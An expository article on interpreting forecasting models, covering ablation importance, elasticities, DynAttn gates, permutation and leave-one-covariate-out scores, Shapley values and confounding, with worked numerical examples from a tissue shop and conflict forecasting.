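# Explaining Forecasts from Flexible Models: Ablation Importance, Elasticities and the Case for Transparent Models

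## What it means to explain a forecast

A forecasting model uses past records and whatever is already known about the coming period to estimate a quantity nobody has observed yet, such as next week's sales, tomorrow's electricity demand or next month's deaths in an armed conflict. Many current models, including neural networks, calculate that estimate using thousands or millions of learned numbers, and people cannot tell from reading them how a higher price or a colder day affects the result. Analysts therefore remove an input and measure the change in forecast error, or change an input slightly and measure the change in the forecast. The resulting figures, which have names such as "importance" and "elasticity", often describe only the model, but they are easily mistaken for facts about the world. Sometimes they do describe the world, for instance how many customers a price rise would drive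 away.

### Forecasts, inputs and errors

A shop might want to know how many boxes of tissues it will sell in a coming week. The horizon is the time between the day of the forecast and that week. It is about a week for restocking a shelf and perhaps several months for a contract with a supplier. The inputs are the price, the season and past sales. An earlier value used in the calculation, such as last week's sales, is a lagged input. Models usually take in a whole window of such values. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) finds this arrangement in both the statistical models of the 1980s and the newest neural networks.

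Price is a driver, meaning an input variable that forecasters think influences the quantity they forecast. Its effect can be delayed. The textbook chapter *Causal models and predictors* gives an example in which customers stock up during a promotion, so a low price this week depresses sales next week. A driver helps only if its value is available in time. The shop sets next week's price and knows the calendar, but it has to use a forecast for next week's weather. A test that uses the weather that actually occurred will therefore overstate the model's accuracy.

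Forecasters fit a model on data from one period, the training period, and judge it on a later period not used in the fitting, the test period. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026) studies a problem very close to the shop's, using simulated weekly sales of 40 tissue products in 731 stores over 156 weeks, calibrated to real store records. Its models are fitted on weeks 1 to 140 and tested on weeks 141 to 156. Many projects also set aside a validation set for choosing among candidate models before the final test. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) places this set between the training and test periods.

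*Error measures*, a chapter of the same textbook, defines the forecast error as the forecast minus the actual value. If the forecast for a week is 10 boxes and 8 are sold, the error is 2. Squaring the errors keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling, and the average of the squares is the mean squared error. Its square root, the root mean squared error or RMSE, is measured in boxes again. Squaring also gives large errors extra weight. In the chapter's example, sales alternate between 10 and 12 over ten periods while the forecast stays at 11, so the mean absolute error and the mean squared error are both 1. If one of the 10s becomes a 20, the mean absolute error rises to 1.8 and the mean squared error to 9. A few exceptional weeks can therefore account for most of an importance score based on squared error.

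### Transparent and flexible models

A transparent model is one whose calculation a person can read directly. *Causal models and predictors* fits a very small one to monthly records of sales and advertising:

Sales = 4,241.03 + 48.77 × Advertising

Anyone can check what this model does. It starts from about $4,241 and adds $48.77 for every dollar of advertising, so a month with $200 of advertising gets a forecast of about $13,995. The equation gets longer with more inputs, and it stays readable only if it is sparse, meaning that it leaves out most possible inputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

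An additive model replaces the straight lines with curves but still treats each input separately. Each input has its own curve, the model adds up the heights of the curves, and a reader can plot the price curve to see the effect of price. The curves can come from classical smoothing methods, boosted trees or small neural networks, one per input, as *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) explains. A model that contains neural networks can therefore still be readable, and it becomes hard to read when it mixes the inputs. The forecasting tool Prophet is also additive. *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (2026) describes it as the sum of a trend made of straight segments, seasonal waves and a linear regression on outside inputs, in that case the weather. Because a plain additive model keeps the inputs separate,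 however, it has to apply the same price curve in flu season and in July.

Flexible models can learn that a discount works differently in the two seasons, along with many other nonlinear effects and interactions, but nobody can read the models directly. Boosted trees, one family of flexible models, start with a small decision tree, add a second that corrects the first one's errors, and so on. The boosted-tree model of Hong and colleagues has 300 trees with up to 63 end points each, and every forecast adds up one end point from each tree. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, is similarly hard to read.

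Earlier time-series models needed a fresh fit for each dataset, as *$t_0$* (2026), the report on one pretrained model, points out. A pretrained model has already learned from a large and varied collection of series, so it can take in the history of a new one, such as tissue sales at a shop absent from its training data, and forecast it without any change to its parameters. The model works out the relation between the shop's price and its sales from that history, at the moment of forecasting. This makes "what the model has learned about price" hard to define, since the model contains no price coefficient to inspect. Some pretrained models, such as TiRex and Moirai 2.0 in the comparison that includes Prophet, do not use the price at all and forecast from the past of the series alone.

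An analyst can explain the forecasts of all these models post hoc, meaning after the model is fitted and without changing it. *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) divides the field into inherently explainable forecasting models and post-hoc methods. It proposes a post-hoc method that changes part of the input history by a few per cent and records how the forecast changes.

### What "why this forecast?" can mean

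Users ask Kreuzer and colleagues, among other things, why the forecast for a certain hour is so low and how they could increase the trend of the forecast. The second question is ambiguous, because entering different numbers into the model can raise the forecast, but a manager who asks it presumably wants the real quantity to rise. "Why this forecast?" can likewise mean at least three different things, and each can have a different answer for the shop's sales model.

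The manager may want to know which inputs the model uses. Ablation importance addresses this by removing or neutralising an input, such as the price, and measuring how much the error grows. The report on *$t_0$* makes a similar comparison for drivers as a group. On a public benchmark, giving the same model its outside inputs raised its skill score by 6.3 points on tasks where the future values were known, and by 2.7 points where only past values were known. But a model can "use" an input in more than one sense. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish functional relevance, where the model's output changes with the input, from risk-based relevance, where the lowest error that a class of models can reach rises without the input.

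The manager may instead want to know how the forecast responds when an input changes. To find out, the manager can raise the price by 1%, hold the other inputs fixed, and see how the forecast changes. The percentage change in the forecast divided by the percentage change in the price is the elasticity. Some flexible models also contain gates, which are learned weights that scale each input as it enters the model. A gate of zero excludes the input, but a nonzero gate gives little indication of whether raising the input would raise or lower the forecast.

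Finally, the manager may be considering a price change and want to know how customers would respond. This response is the driver effect, the change in real sales if someone changed the price and left other conditions alone. It is a fact about shoppers and would be the same if the shop had no forecasting model.

### How the answers come apart

Suppose the shop's records hold the price twice, once from the shelf label and once from the till, and the two always agree. A fitted model may take half of its price response from each column. An analyst who deletes either column and refits the model finds no loss of accuracy. Nudging one column moves the forecast only half as much as nudging both, and a real price change would move both. Raskutti and colleagues give a stripped-down version of this example, in which the output equals half of one input plus half of its exact copy. The model's output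 depends on the shelf-label price even though a refitted model would be just as accurate without it, and neither finding measures how price affects sales.

A driver can also have a large effect in the world even though the model doesn't use it. Say the shop announces next week's price on Friday, customers place orders over the weekend, and price affects sales only through those orders. Once the model includes the weekend orders, the price adds nothing to the forecast. An accurate model can work without the price, and if it does, the price's ablation importance and elasticity are both zero. But a price cut would still increase orders and therefore sales. Raskutti and colleagues show the same pattern with a chain in which one variable affects another only through a third.

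In practice, the most troublesome case involves the reasons prices change. Hong and colleagues write the forecaster's quantity as E[q | p, x], the expected, or average, number of units sold (q) given the price (p) and the other recorded inputs (x). This describes the sales that typically went with that price and those conditions in the data. The manager's quantity is E[q | do(p), x], the expected sales if someone set the price to p and left the other conditions as they were. The "do" indicates that someone sets the price rather than merely observing it.

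These would be the same number if shops changed their prices at random, but they don't. A retailer may discount more deeply in a week when it expects strong demand, perhaps because of a local event that isn't in the sales records. Both the discount and the event raise sales that week, but a model with data only on the discount attributes both effects to it. The event is a confounder, a factor that influences both the driver and the outcome, so the association between them differs from the driver's effect.

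A linear example from Hong and colleagues gives the size of the mistake. Let

log q = β log p + ξ + ε

log p = −δξ + ν

where β is the true effect of price, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the unrecorded demand, δ measures how strongly the shop cuts its price when demand is high, and ε and ν are random noise. A model fitted to such data learns the slope

β − δ × Var(ξ) / Var(log p)

in which Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. With a true β of −2 and a second term of 0.5, the model learns −2.5. It then predicts that a 10% price rise will cut sales by about 21%, when the real loss would be about 17%. More weeks of data from the same shop do not help. They pin down −2.5 more precisely.

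The error can also reverse the sign of an effect. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulate a company whose sales staff offer the biggest discounts to the customers they think least likely to renew a subscription. Boosted trees fitted to these data predict fewer renewals as discounts grow, even though discounts slightly raise renewals in the simulation. Whether the estimated effect is too high or too low depends on who sets the driver and why, which the data usually don't include.

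Confounding is less of a problem when the confounder is recorded and included as an input. Even if tissues are discounted every flu season, a model with season as an input can compare high-price and low-price weeks within the same season. Hong and colleagues note that E[q | p, x] and E[q | do(p), x] are equal once the inputs include every confounder. This equality holds for the true averages, which a fitted model can still get wrong. In the simulation by Dillon and colleagues, advertising has no effect on renewals and the model has access to everything that drives advertising, yet the boosted trees estimate a positive effect because advertising summarises two inputs that do affect renewals.

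The forecasts are still useful for deciding how many boxes to order at the prices the shop normally charges, because E[q | p, x] is the right quantity for that decision. *Causal models and predictors* even defends forecasting a country's births from its number of storks if nothing better is available. Problems arise when someone uses the model to choose a price. Its forecasts can then also become less accurate, because the shop no longer behaves as it did in the training period.

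Even without confounding, a model can wrongly predict the response to a price outside the range in its data, such as $4 for a shop that has never charged more than $3. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained time-series models, large language models and simple regressions on simulated systems with built-in driver effects. The models' improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value ranged from 48 to 85% when the future repeated driver values from the history, and from −7 to 50% when it went beyond them.

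### Faithfulness, and the dispute over transparent models

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. "The forecast is high because of the discount" will convince most shop managers, but it is unfaithful if the model copied last year's figure for the same week. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. "Bigger discounts go with fewer renewals" sounds wrong to a manager, but it faithfully describes the boosted trees in the subscription example.

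A close match between forecasts does not guarantee faithfulness either. If the shop cuts its prices every December, a stand-in model that uses only the month may reproduce the forecasts of a model that uses only the price. Rudin makes this point about COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, but she argues that COMPAS itself may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race.

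An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model and still mislead about the driver effect. This is also true of transparent models. Readers can see the whole equation for advertising and sales, but the textbook warns them not to use its $48.77 figure to plan their advertising budget, because higher sales may have paid for the advertising.

Researchers disagree about how to get a faithful account of a forecast. Rudin argues for using transparent models in high-stakes decisions, on the grounds that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere and that a flexible model often forecasts no better when the inputs are well constructed. Kreuzer and colleagues observe that the leading forecasting models are generally opaque, and they look for better ways to explain them after they are fitted.

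## How gates, ablation importance and elasticities are calculated

DynAttn, a neural network that forecasts deaths in armed conflict, provides gates, ablation importance and elasticities. In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) fit a separate copy to each country and to each square of land about 50 km across to forecast the number of deaths in each of the next 12 months. Each country and square therefore has its own gates and scores.

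### From the input window to the forecast

The country models have 123 inputs, including past deaths at several lags, violence nearby, drought indices, population and infant mortality. For each forecast date, a model takes in a window of about 48 months of these values. The inputs come in very different units, so the model first standardises them. It subtracts an input's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread:

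z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

An input that stands at 90, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, becomes −0.5, or half a standard deviation below its mean. DynAttn calculates the mean and standard deviation from the history up to the forecast date, so that data from later months can't leak into the forecast.

The model then multiplies each standardised input by its gate:

g = max(softplus(γ) − 0.0001, 0)

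Here softplus(γ) = ln(1 + e^γ), and γ (gamma) is a number the model learns in training. Softplus turns any γ into a positive number. A γ of 0 gives a gate of about 0.69, and a γ of −5 gives one of about 0.007. Subtracting 0.0001 lets a gate close completely once γ falls below about −9.2.

Training adjusts γ and all the other parameters to make a total called the loss as small as possible. The loss measures how badly the forecasts fit the recorded deaths, and it also includes a penalty on the gates, the elastic net:

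λ × [α × (sum of the gates) + (1 − α) × (sum of the squared gates)]

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The plain sum pushes the gates of unhelpful inputs all the way to zero, while the squares keep any one gate from growing very large. A gate stays open only if its input improves the fit by more than the open gate adds to the penalty. All 12 horizons share one set of gates. According to Iacus and colleagues, separate gates for each horizon drift in such sparse data, which makes the ablation and elasticity scores less reliable.

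The gated inputs then go to the attention encoder, the part that makes DynAttn a flexible model. The encoder converts each month's inputs into a list of 256 numbers and adds a code for the month's position in the window. It then repeatedly updates each month's list with a weighted average of the lists for the whole window, using weights calculated from the lists themselves. An extra list, not tied to any month, summarizes the window. Deaths in one month and drought in another can interact in that summary in ways that nobody could work out by reading the parameters. A country model has 888,180 parameters, and only 123 of them set the gates.

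The last layers turn the summary into a probability distribution for the number of deaths. Conflict records contain a great many months without deaths and a few with thousands, so Iacus and colleagues use a zero-inflated negative binomial distribution. It combines an extra probability of zero deaths, π, with a widely spread distribution of counts whose mean is μ. The forecast is the expected count:

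ŷ = (1 − π) × μ

If π is 0.6 and μ is 50, the forecast is 20 deaths. It rises to 22 if either π falls to 0.56 or μ rises to 55. Violence has become more likely in the first case and deadlier in the second, but ablation importance and elasticity use only ŷ, so they can't distinguish the two.

### What a gate shows

Reading the gates off a trained model takes no further calculation. But a gate only scales an input as it enters the network, and later layers can amplify an input with a small gate, so a gate twice as large doesn't mean twice the effect on the forecast. Gates are also never negative, so they don't show the direction of an effect.

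Iacus and colleagues use the gates mainly to shortlist inputs. They rank a country's inputs by gate, keep the top 10% of those with open gates, and calculate ablation importance and elasticity only for these. With 123 inputs, the shortlist has at most about 12 entries. The other inputs are left unscored rather than given a score of zero. Because the ranking is relative, even a country whose gates are all close to zero gets a shortlist.

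The Temporal Fusion Transformer, an earlier forecasting network, has variable-selection weights that look similar to DynAttn's gates but work differently (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019, *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*). A small network processes each input separately. Another network takes in all the inputs and produces one weight for each, using a softmax function so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The model then takes a weighted sum of the processed inputs. These weights change with every forecast and time step, whereas a trained DynAttn model applies the same gate to every month in the window.

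Lim and colleagues summarise each input by its median weight over the test period. In their model of daily grocery sales, promotions have a median weight of 0.170 among the inputs with known future values and 0.075 among the past inputs. These two weights can't be compared directly, because each set of weights adds up to 1 separately. With eight future inputs and eleven past ones, equal weights would be 0.125 and 0.091. An input that is alone in its set, like the customer's identity in their electricity model, always gets a weight of 1, whether or not it is useful. DynAttn's gates don't have to add up to a fixed total.

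Lim and colleagues also replaced the changing weights with fixed trainable coefficients, which are closer to DynAttn's gates, and the loss for forecasts of the 90th percentile rose by more than 4% on average. The changing weights therefore improved the forecasts somewhat, but they don't give each input one fixed weight that a reader can look up.

### Ablation importance in DynAttn

To ablate an input, Iacus and colleagues force its gate to zero, leave the rest of the fitted model alone and forecast again. If SE is the squared error of the original forecast, and SE₋ⱼ is the squared error with the gate of input j closed, then the ablation importance of the input is

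Δⱼ = average over forecast dates of (SE₋ⱼ − SE) / SE

A Δ of 0.4 means that the squared error rises by 40% on average.

When an input's gate is closed, the network receives a zero for every month. Because the input is standardised, zero stands for its mean, not for an unknown value. If the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, zero stands for 100 + 0 × 20 = 100, and the forecast is the one the model would make if the input had stayed at 100 throughout the window. Ablation importance therefore measures the value of knowing how an input departs from its own average. Some of the conflict data are geographic distances, which never change within a country. They always equal their average, so closing their gates can't affect the forecasts of that country's model, however much location matters for conflict.

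Forecasting standardises each input using its mean up to the forecast date, but the ablations standardise it over the entire series, which Iacus and colleagues do for numerical stability. If an input has risen over the years, its mean might be 100 up to the forecast date and 120 over the full series. With a standard deviation of 20 in both cases, a value of 110 enters the forecast as +0.5 but the ablation as −0.5. The errors in the ablation can therefore differ from the errors of the forecasts that the model would have issued at the time.

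The averaging in the formula can also mislead. Suppose there are two forecast dates, and closing a gate makes a small error larger and a large error slightly smaller:

| Date | Error with the input | Error without it | Squared error | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 → 1 | +9,900% |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 100 → 81 | −19% |

Removing the input cuts the total squared error by 18%, from 100.01 to 82. Yet the average relative change is about +4,940%, which makes the input look indispensable. The first date accounts for almost all of that average because its original error was tiny.

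This problem arises easily with conflict data. In a peaceful month, a forecast of 0.01 deaths has a squared error of 0.0001, and almost any change to the forecast is huge by comparison. Adding up the squared errors before dividing would avoid the problem, but the score would then depend mostly on the few months with the largest errors. Either average can be used, but they can rank the same inputs in different orders, so readers need to know which one a study used.

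### Other ways to remove an input

Setting an input to its mean is one of many ways to remove it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 existing explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes inputs, which aspect of the model's behaviour it measures, and how it condenses the results into a score. DynAttn's ablation sets inputs to their mean, measures squared error, and removes one input at a time. Changing any of these choices gives a different measure, even if it is also called "importance".

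The simplest replacement is zero. On a standardised scale zero is the mean, but on the original scale it can be unrealistic. For example, if a model was trained only on tissue prices from $2 to $3, its forecast at a price of zero may be unreliable. Zero can stand for "missing" if the training data included gaps filled with zeros, because the model has then learned to forecast without the input.

Permutation avoids choosing a replacement value. The analyst shuffles the input's recorded values among the cases, so that each week's forecast uses a real price from some other week, and measures the increase in error. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, write this as

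importance = E[L(f(x with input j shuffled), y)] − E[L(f(x), y)]

where f is the fitted model, L is the loss, such as the squared error, y is the actual outcome, and E stands for the average. In practice, analysts shuffle many times and average the results.

Shuffling an input and setting it to its mean can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model uses it. Suppose a model's forecast of electricity demand depends only on temperature and rises with the distance from 18°C. Half of the recorded days are at 28°C and half at 8°C. Shuffling only swaps temperatures that give the same forecast, so the importance is zero. Setting every temperature to the mean of 18°C, which no recorded day had, lowers every forecast. Real temperatures vary more, but the example shows that an input can score zero because of the replacement values even when the model uses it.

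Time series need extra care because neighbouring values are related. In *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, Sood and Craven (2021) swap an input's values between cases, such as hospital patients, over either the whole history or the same stretch of time. They then search for the period that matters. Separately, they shuffle the values within that period to test whether the model uses their order. Shuffling last month's prices would change the output of a model that responds to a rising price, but not of one that uses only the average.

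In *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026) study models whose only inputs are past values of the series being forecast. They replace a lag with an estimate calculated from the other lags, which removes only the information that the lag adds to the others. They tested this on a simulated series in which each value depends on the values one and three steps earlier but not directly on the value two steps earlier. Lags one and three stood out in the scores for both a classical statistical model and a neural network.

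All of these methods keep the fitted model. The alternative is to train a new model without the input, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. The new model can get the same information from other inputs, so the score reflects whether the input is replaceable. LOCO also takes far more computing. Applying it to every input of DynAttn's 191 country models would take 23,493 additional fits.

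Analysts can also remove several inputs at once. This makes sense when many columns represent one driver, such as the prices of the past eight weeks. Au and colleagues shuffle all the columns of a group in the same way, which preserves the relationships within the group. They also measure how well a group does alone by comparing a model that uses only that group with one that always predicts the average outcome.

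The methods disagree sharply in one of their simulations, which has 1,000 cases and three groups of ten inputs. Group 2 is a near-copy of group 1, and group 3 is almost unrelated to both. The outcome depends twice as strongly on the signal behind groups 1 and 2 as on the signal behind group 3. Au and colleagues fitted a support vector machine, another kind of flexible model, and found these scores:

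| Group | Shuffled in the fitted model | Left out, with retraining | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

Group 1 has the highest score when its values are shuffled, but no importance when the model is retrained without it. Both results are right, as they were for the shop's two identical price columns. Shuffling shows how much the current model depends on a group, so an analyst deciding whether to stop paying for a data source should retrain instead.

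Neither score shows that dropping groups 1 and 2 together would seriously hurt accuracy. Au and colleagues instead start with no inputs and repeatedly add the group that reduces the error most, until the improvement falls below a threshold. Over 100 random subsamples, group 1 came first 46 times and group 2 came first 54 times. Group 3 was always second and cut the mean squared error from 1.2 to 0.2 on average. Adding the remaining group reduced the error by more than a very low threshold only 15 times. Whichever twin group comes first gets nearly all of the credit, so scores from this procedure mean little without the order.

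### Importance for accuracy and influence on the forecast

Removing an input has two effects that are easy to confuse. It changes the forecast, and it may change the error. Let e be the original error and d the change in the forecast when the analyst removes the input. Then

new squared error − old squared error = (e + d)² − e² = d² + 2ed

The term d² measures influence, and the whole expression measures importance for accuracy. In the tissue shop, suppose the forecast is 10 boxes and sales are 8, so e is 2. If removing the price lowers the forecast to 6, d is −4 and the influence is 16. But the squared error is 4 both before and after, so the importance is zero. If the forecast had fallen to 7 instead, the squared error would have fallen to 1 and the importance would have been negative.

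Cardenas and colleagues define both measures for lagged inputs, one as the average of d² and the other as the average change in squared error. Over many dates the two agree if e and d are unrelated, because the term 2ed then averages to about zero. They differ when a model uses an input badly, for instance because it has learned a chance pattern from the training period, since the input then moves the forecasts without improving them.

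Sood and Craven's simulated models include small terms for inputs that have nothing to do with the outcome. Shuffling such an input changes the output without consistently raising the loss. They therefore count an input as important only if shuffling it raises the loss more often than chance would explain. Their test compares the original loss with the losses after many shuffles. With 50 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a stricter threshold needs more shuffles.

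### Elasticities at a point and after a finite shock

Elasticity is a measure of influence, and unlike ablation importance it has a sign. Economists usually define it at a point, for an extremely small change in the input:

elasticity = (slope of the forecast) × (input / forecast)

Analysts of flexible models more often apply a finite shock, such as a rise of 1% or 10%. The result differs from the elasticity at a point whenever the response is curved. If sales are proportional to 1 / price², the elasticity at every point is −2. But a 10% price rise cuts sales by about 17%, which gives an elasticity of −1.7, and a 10% price cut raises them by about 23%, which gives −2.3. A 1% rise gives −1.97.

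The choice of shock matters more for boosted trees, because their forecasts move in steps. Suppose a tree forecasts 12 boxes for prices up to $2.50 and 9 boxes above that. The slope is zero everywhere except at the step, so the elasticity at a point is zero or undefined. From $2.40, a 1% price rise doesn't change the forecast, but a 10% rise crosses the step and cuts the forecast by 25%, which gives an elasticity of −2.5. From $2.00, even a 10% rise has no effect. A sum of several hundred trees has many smaller steps, but very small shocks can still miss them.

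DynAttn uses a finite shock of 10%. Iacus and colleagues multiply an input by 1.1 in every month of the window, leave the other inputs unchanged and calculate a new forecast, ŷ₊. Their score is

Elasⱼ = average over forecast dates of (ŷ₊ − ŷ) / (|ŷ| + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They do not divide by the size of the shock. A score of 0.03 therefore means that the forecast rises by 3% after a 10% shock, which is an elasticity of 0.3 in the usual sense. The shock is also a lasting one. It represents a driver that has been higher for about four years, and the response may be quite different from the response to a single unusual month.

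The formula contains a more serious difficulty. As Iacus and colleagues write it, the shock applies to the standardised window. The input with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and a value of 90 has a standardised value of −0.5. Multiplying by 1.1 gives −0.55, and converting back gives 100 − 0.55 × 20 = 89. "Plus 10%" has lowered the input. In general, the shock pushes each value away from the mean by a tenth of its distance from it:

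| Original value | After 10% on the standardised value | After 10% on the original value |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56 | 66 |
| 90 | 89 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 120 | 122 | 132 |

This can make a positive response look negative. For example, a model with a one-month window whose forecast is always half the input has an elasticity of 1, so a real 10% rise in the input would raise the forecast by 10%. With the standardised shock, the forecast falls by 1.1% when the input is 90 and rises by 1.7% when it is 120, an average of about +0.3% over the two dates. In a longer window with values on both sides of the mean, the shock raises some months and lowers others, so it makes the input more variable without raising its overall level.

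Iacus and colleagues may have programmed something different from what they wrote. If the software multiplies the original values and then standardises them with the unchanged mean and standard deviation, an input of 90 does become 99. The printed definition isn't enough to tell whether the software multiplies before standardising, and the sign of a reported elasticity can depend on that order.

Even a correctly applied percentage shock needs a scale with a natural zero. Raising 10°C by 10% gives 11°C, but raising the same starting temperature in Fahrenheit, 50°F, by 10% gives 55°F, or about 12.8°C. Adding 10% to a drought index of −1 gives −1.1, which is a decrease. For a yes-or-no input such as a holiday, an analyst can compare the forecasts for "yes" and "no" instead.

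For their charts, Iacus and colleagues average the ablation and elasticity scores over the 12 horizons and divide them by the largest absolute score among the same country's inputs. An effect that is positive at one month and negative at 12 months can disappear when averaged. The top input then has a score of 1 or −1 whether it changes the forecast by 0.1% or by 40%, so effect sizes can't be compared between countries. An ablation score of 0.4 means 40% of the country's largest score. Iacus and colleagues interpret scores above 0.4 for Rwanda as a 40% increase in error. These appear to be the scaled scores, and if they are, that interpretation doesn't follow.

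### Shapley values and effect curves

Shapley values divide the credit for a forecast among its inputs. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. An analyst starts from a baseline forecast, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the forecast. Because that change can depend on the order in which the inputs are revealed, an input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

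Suppose a model has two inputs, price and season, and its baseline forecast is 10 boxes. Revealing only the season raises the forecast to 14, revealing only the price raises it to 12, and revealing both raises it to 20. The price adds 2 if it is revealed first and 6 if it is revealed after the season, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The season adds 4 if it is revealed first and 8 if it is revealed after the price, so its Shapley value is 6. The two values add up to the whole difference between 10 and 20, including the part that arises only when a low price and flu season coincide.

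The number of combinations doubles with every additional input and reaches about 10³⁷ for 123 inputs, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of the orders in which inputs can be added. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for forecasting* describes a commercial version whose baseline uses the median for numerical inputs and the most common value for categories. It warns that Shapley values may change significantly with another baseline. A Shapley value of 4 boxes for the price is therefore always relative to a baseline price.

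Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three ways to treat the inputs not yet revealed: fixing them at a reference value, drawing them at random from the data, and drawing only values that fit the inputs already revealed. The two kinds of random draw generally produce different Shapley values when the inputs are correlated. Analysts can also apply the method to errors instead of forecasts, as Cardenas and colleagues do, to measure each input's importance for accuracy.

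Some tools explain a second model that imitates the forecasting model. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) trains boosted trees to imitate the forecasts of any given model, using readable inputs such as last week's sales or the day of the week, and then calculates Shapley values for the trees. These values describe the trees, which, like the linear stand-in for COMPAS, may work differently from the original model.

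Elasticities and Shapley values give single numbers, but an input's effect often changes along its range. A partial dependence plot shows it as a curve. To find the height of the curve at a price of $3, the analyst enters $3 for every week in the data, leaves all the other inputs as recorded, and averages the forecasts:

PD(3) = average over all weeks of f(price = 3, other inputs as recorded)

Repeating this for other prices traces out the curve. If the shop only ever charges $3 outside flu season, the average includes flu-season weeks at $3, a combination absent from the data.

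Accumulated local effects avoid most of these unfamiliar combinations by changing the price only slightly. The analyst divides the price range into short intervals, such as $2.40 to $2.50. For each week whose actual price lies in an interval, the analyst subtracts the forecast at the lower end from the forecast at the upper end, then averages these differences within the interval. Adding up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest gives a curve, which the analyst usually shifts so that its average is zero. Au and colleagues consider this method more suitable than partial dependence for correlated inputs. Curves from either method can show that the forecast barely responds to price below $2.40 and drops steeply above it, a pattern that one elasticity averaged over all weeks would hide.

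## Mathematical limits on what the measures show

Two models can make exactly the same forecasts and still get very different importance scores. This happens most simply with two identical inputs, like the shop's two price columns. Let x1 and x2 always be equal, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the outcome be

y = 2x + noise

where x is the shared value and the noise also has a variance of 1. The best forecast is 2x, which has a mean squared error of 1. A model can calculate it as 2x1, as x1 + x2 or even as 5x1 − 3x2. Test data can't distinguish between these models, because their forecasts always agree.

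If an analyst ablates x1 by setting it to its mean, the model 2x1 forecasts 0 every time. Its error becomes 2x + noise, so its mean squared error rises from 1 to 4 + 1 = 5, or by 400%. The model x1 + x2 still forecasts x, and its error rises only to 2, or by 100%. In general, a weight of w on x1 adds w² to the error when the analyst uses the mean and 2w² when the analyst shuffles the values:

| Model | x1 set to its mean | x1 shuffled | Retrained without x1 | Both set to their means |
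|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x1 | +400% | +800% | 0 | +400% |
| x1 + x2 | +100% | +200% | 0 | +400% |
| 5x1 − 3x2 | +2,500% | +5,000% | 0 | +400% |
| 2x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +400% |

Details of the training determine which of these models an analyst gets. A penalty on squared weights favours x1 + x2, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². A penalty on the plain sum of the weights is the same for 2x1 and x1 + x2, so the result may depend on the random numbers used to start the training.

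Scores from a fixed model therefore describe one way of doing the calculation. They are useful if, for example, the data feed for x1 might fail and the software would replace the missing values with the mean, because the error of the model 2x1 would then be five times as large. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) distinguishes this importance to a given model from importance to the prediction task, which is measured by retraining.

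The last column of the table is the only one that is the same for every model and shows that the information matters. Retraining without either input also gives +400%. Analysts could not calculate this figure from the two separate retraining scores, which are both zero. They should therefore remove inputs together when those inputs carry much the same information.

### The theory of leaving an input out

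Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, turned leave-one-covariate-out retraining, or LOCO, into a statistical test. They fit the models with and without the input on one half of the data and compare them on the other half:

excess error = |y − forecast without the input| − |y − forecast with the input|

A standard test then shows whether the median excess error is above zero. In one simulation with 200 cases and 500 inputs, only five inputs affected the outcome. A sparse linear model selected 17, including all five. The confidence intervals for the five were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were around zero.

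The model need not be correct for the test to be valid, but the cases must be independent draws from one distribution, which is rarely true of forecasting data. If a model without the price does badly this week, it will probably do badly next week too, so 50 weeks contain less evidence than 50 independent cases, and the test can overstate how certain a result is.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, study the quantity that such a test estimates. Let μ(x) be the true average outcome given all the inputs, and μ₋ⱼ(x) the true average given all inputs except the j-th. With squared errors,

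LOCO = E[(μ(x) − μ₋ⱼ(x))²]

This is both the average squared change in the best forecast and the increase in the lowest possible error. The two were separate measures for a fitted model, but they coincide here because neither forecast can be improved with the inputs it has. If μ is linear and the input has the coefficient β, the formula becomes

LOCO = β² × (variance of the part of the input that the other inputs cannot predict)

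For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the second factor is 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the score the input would have if the two were uncorrelated, 0.9 leaves 19%, and 0.99 leaves 2%. Shuffling an input of a linear model adds 2β² to the error regardless of the correlation.

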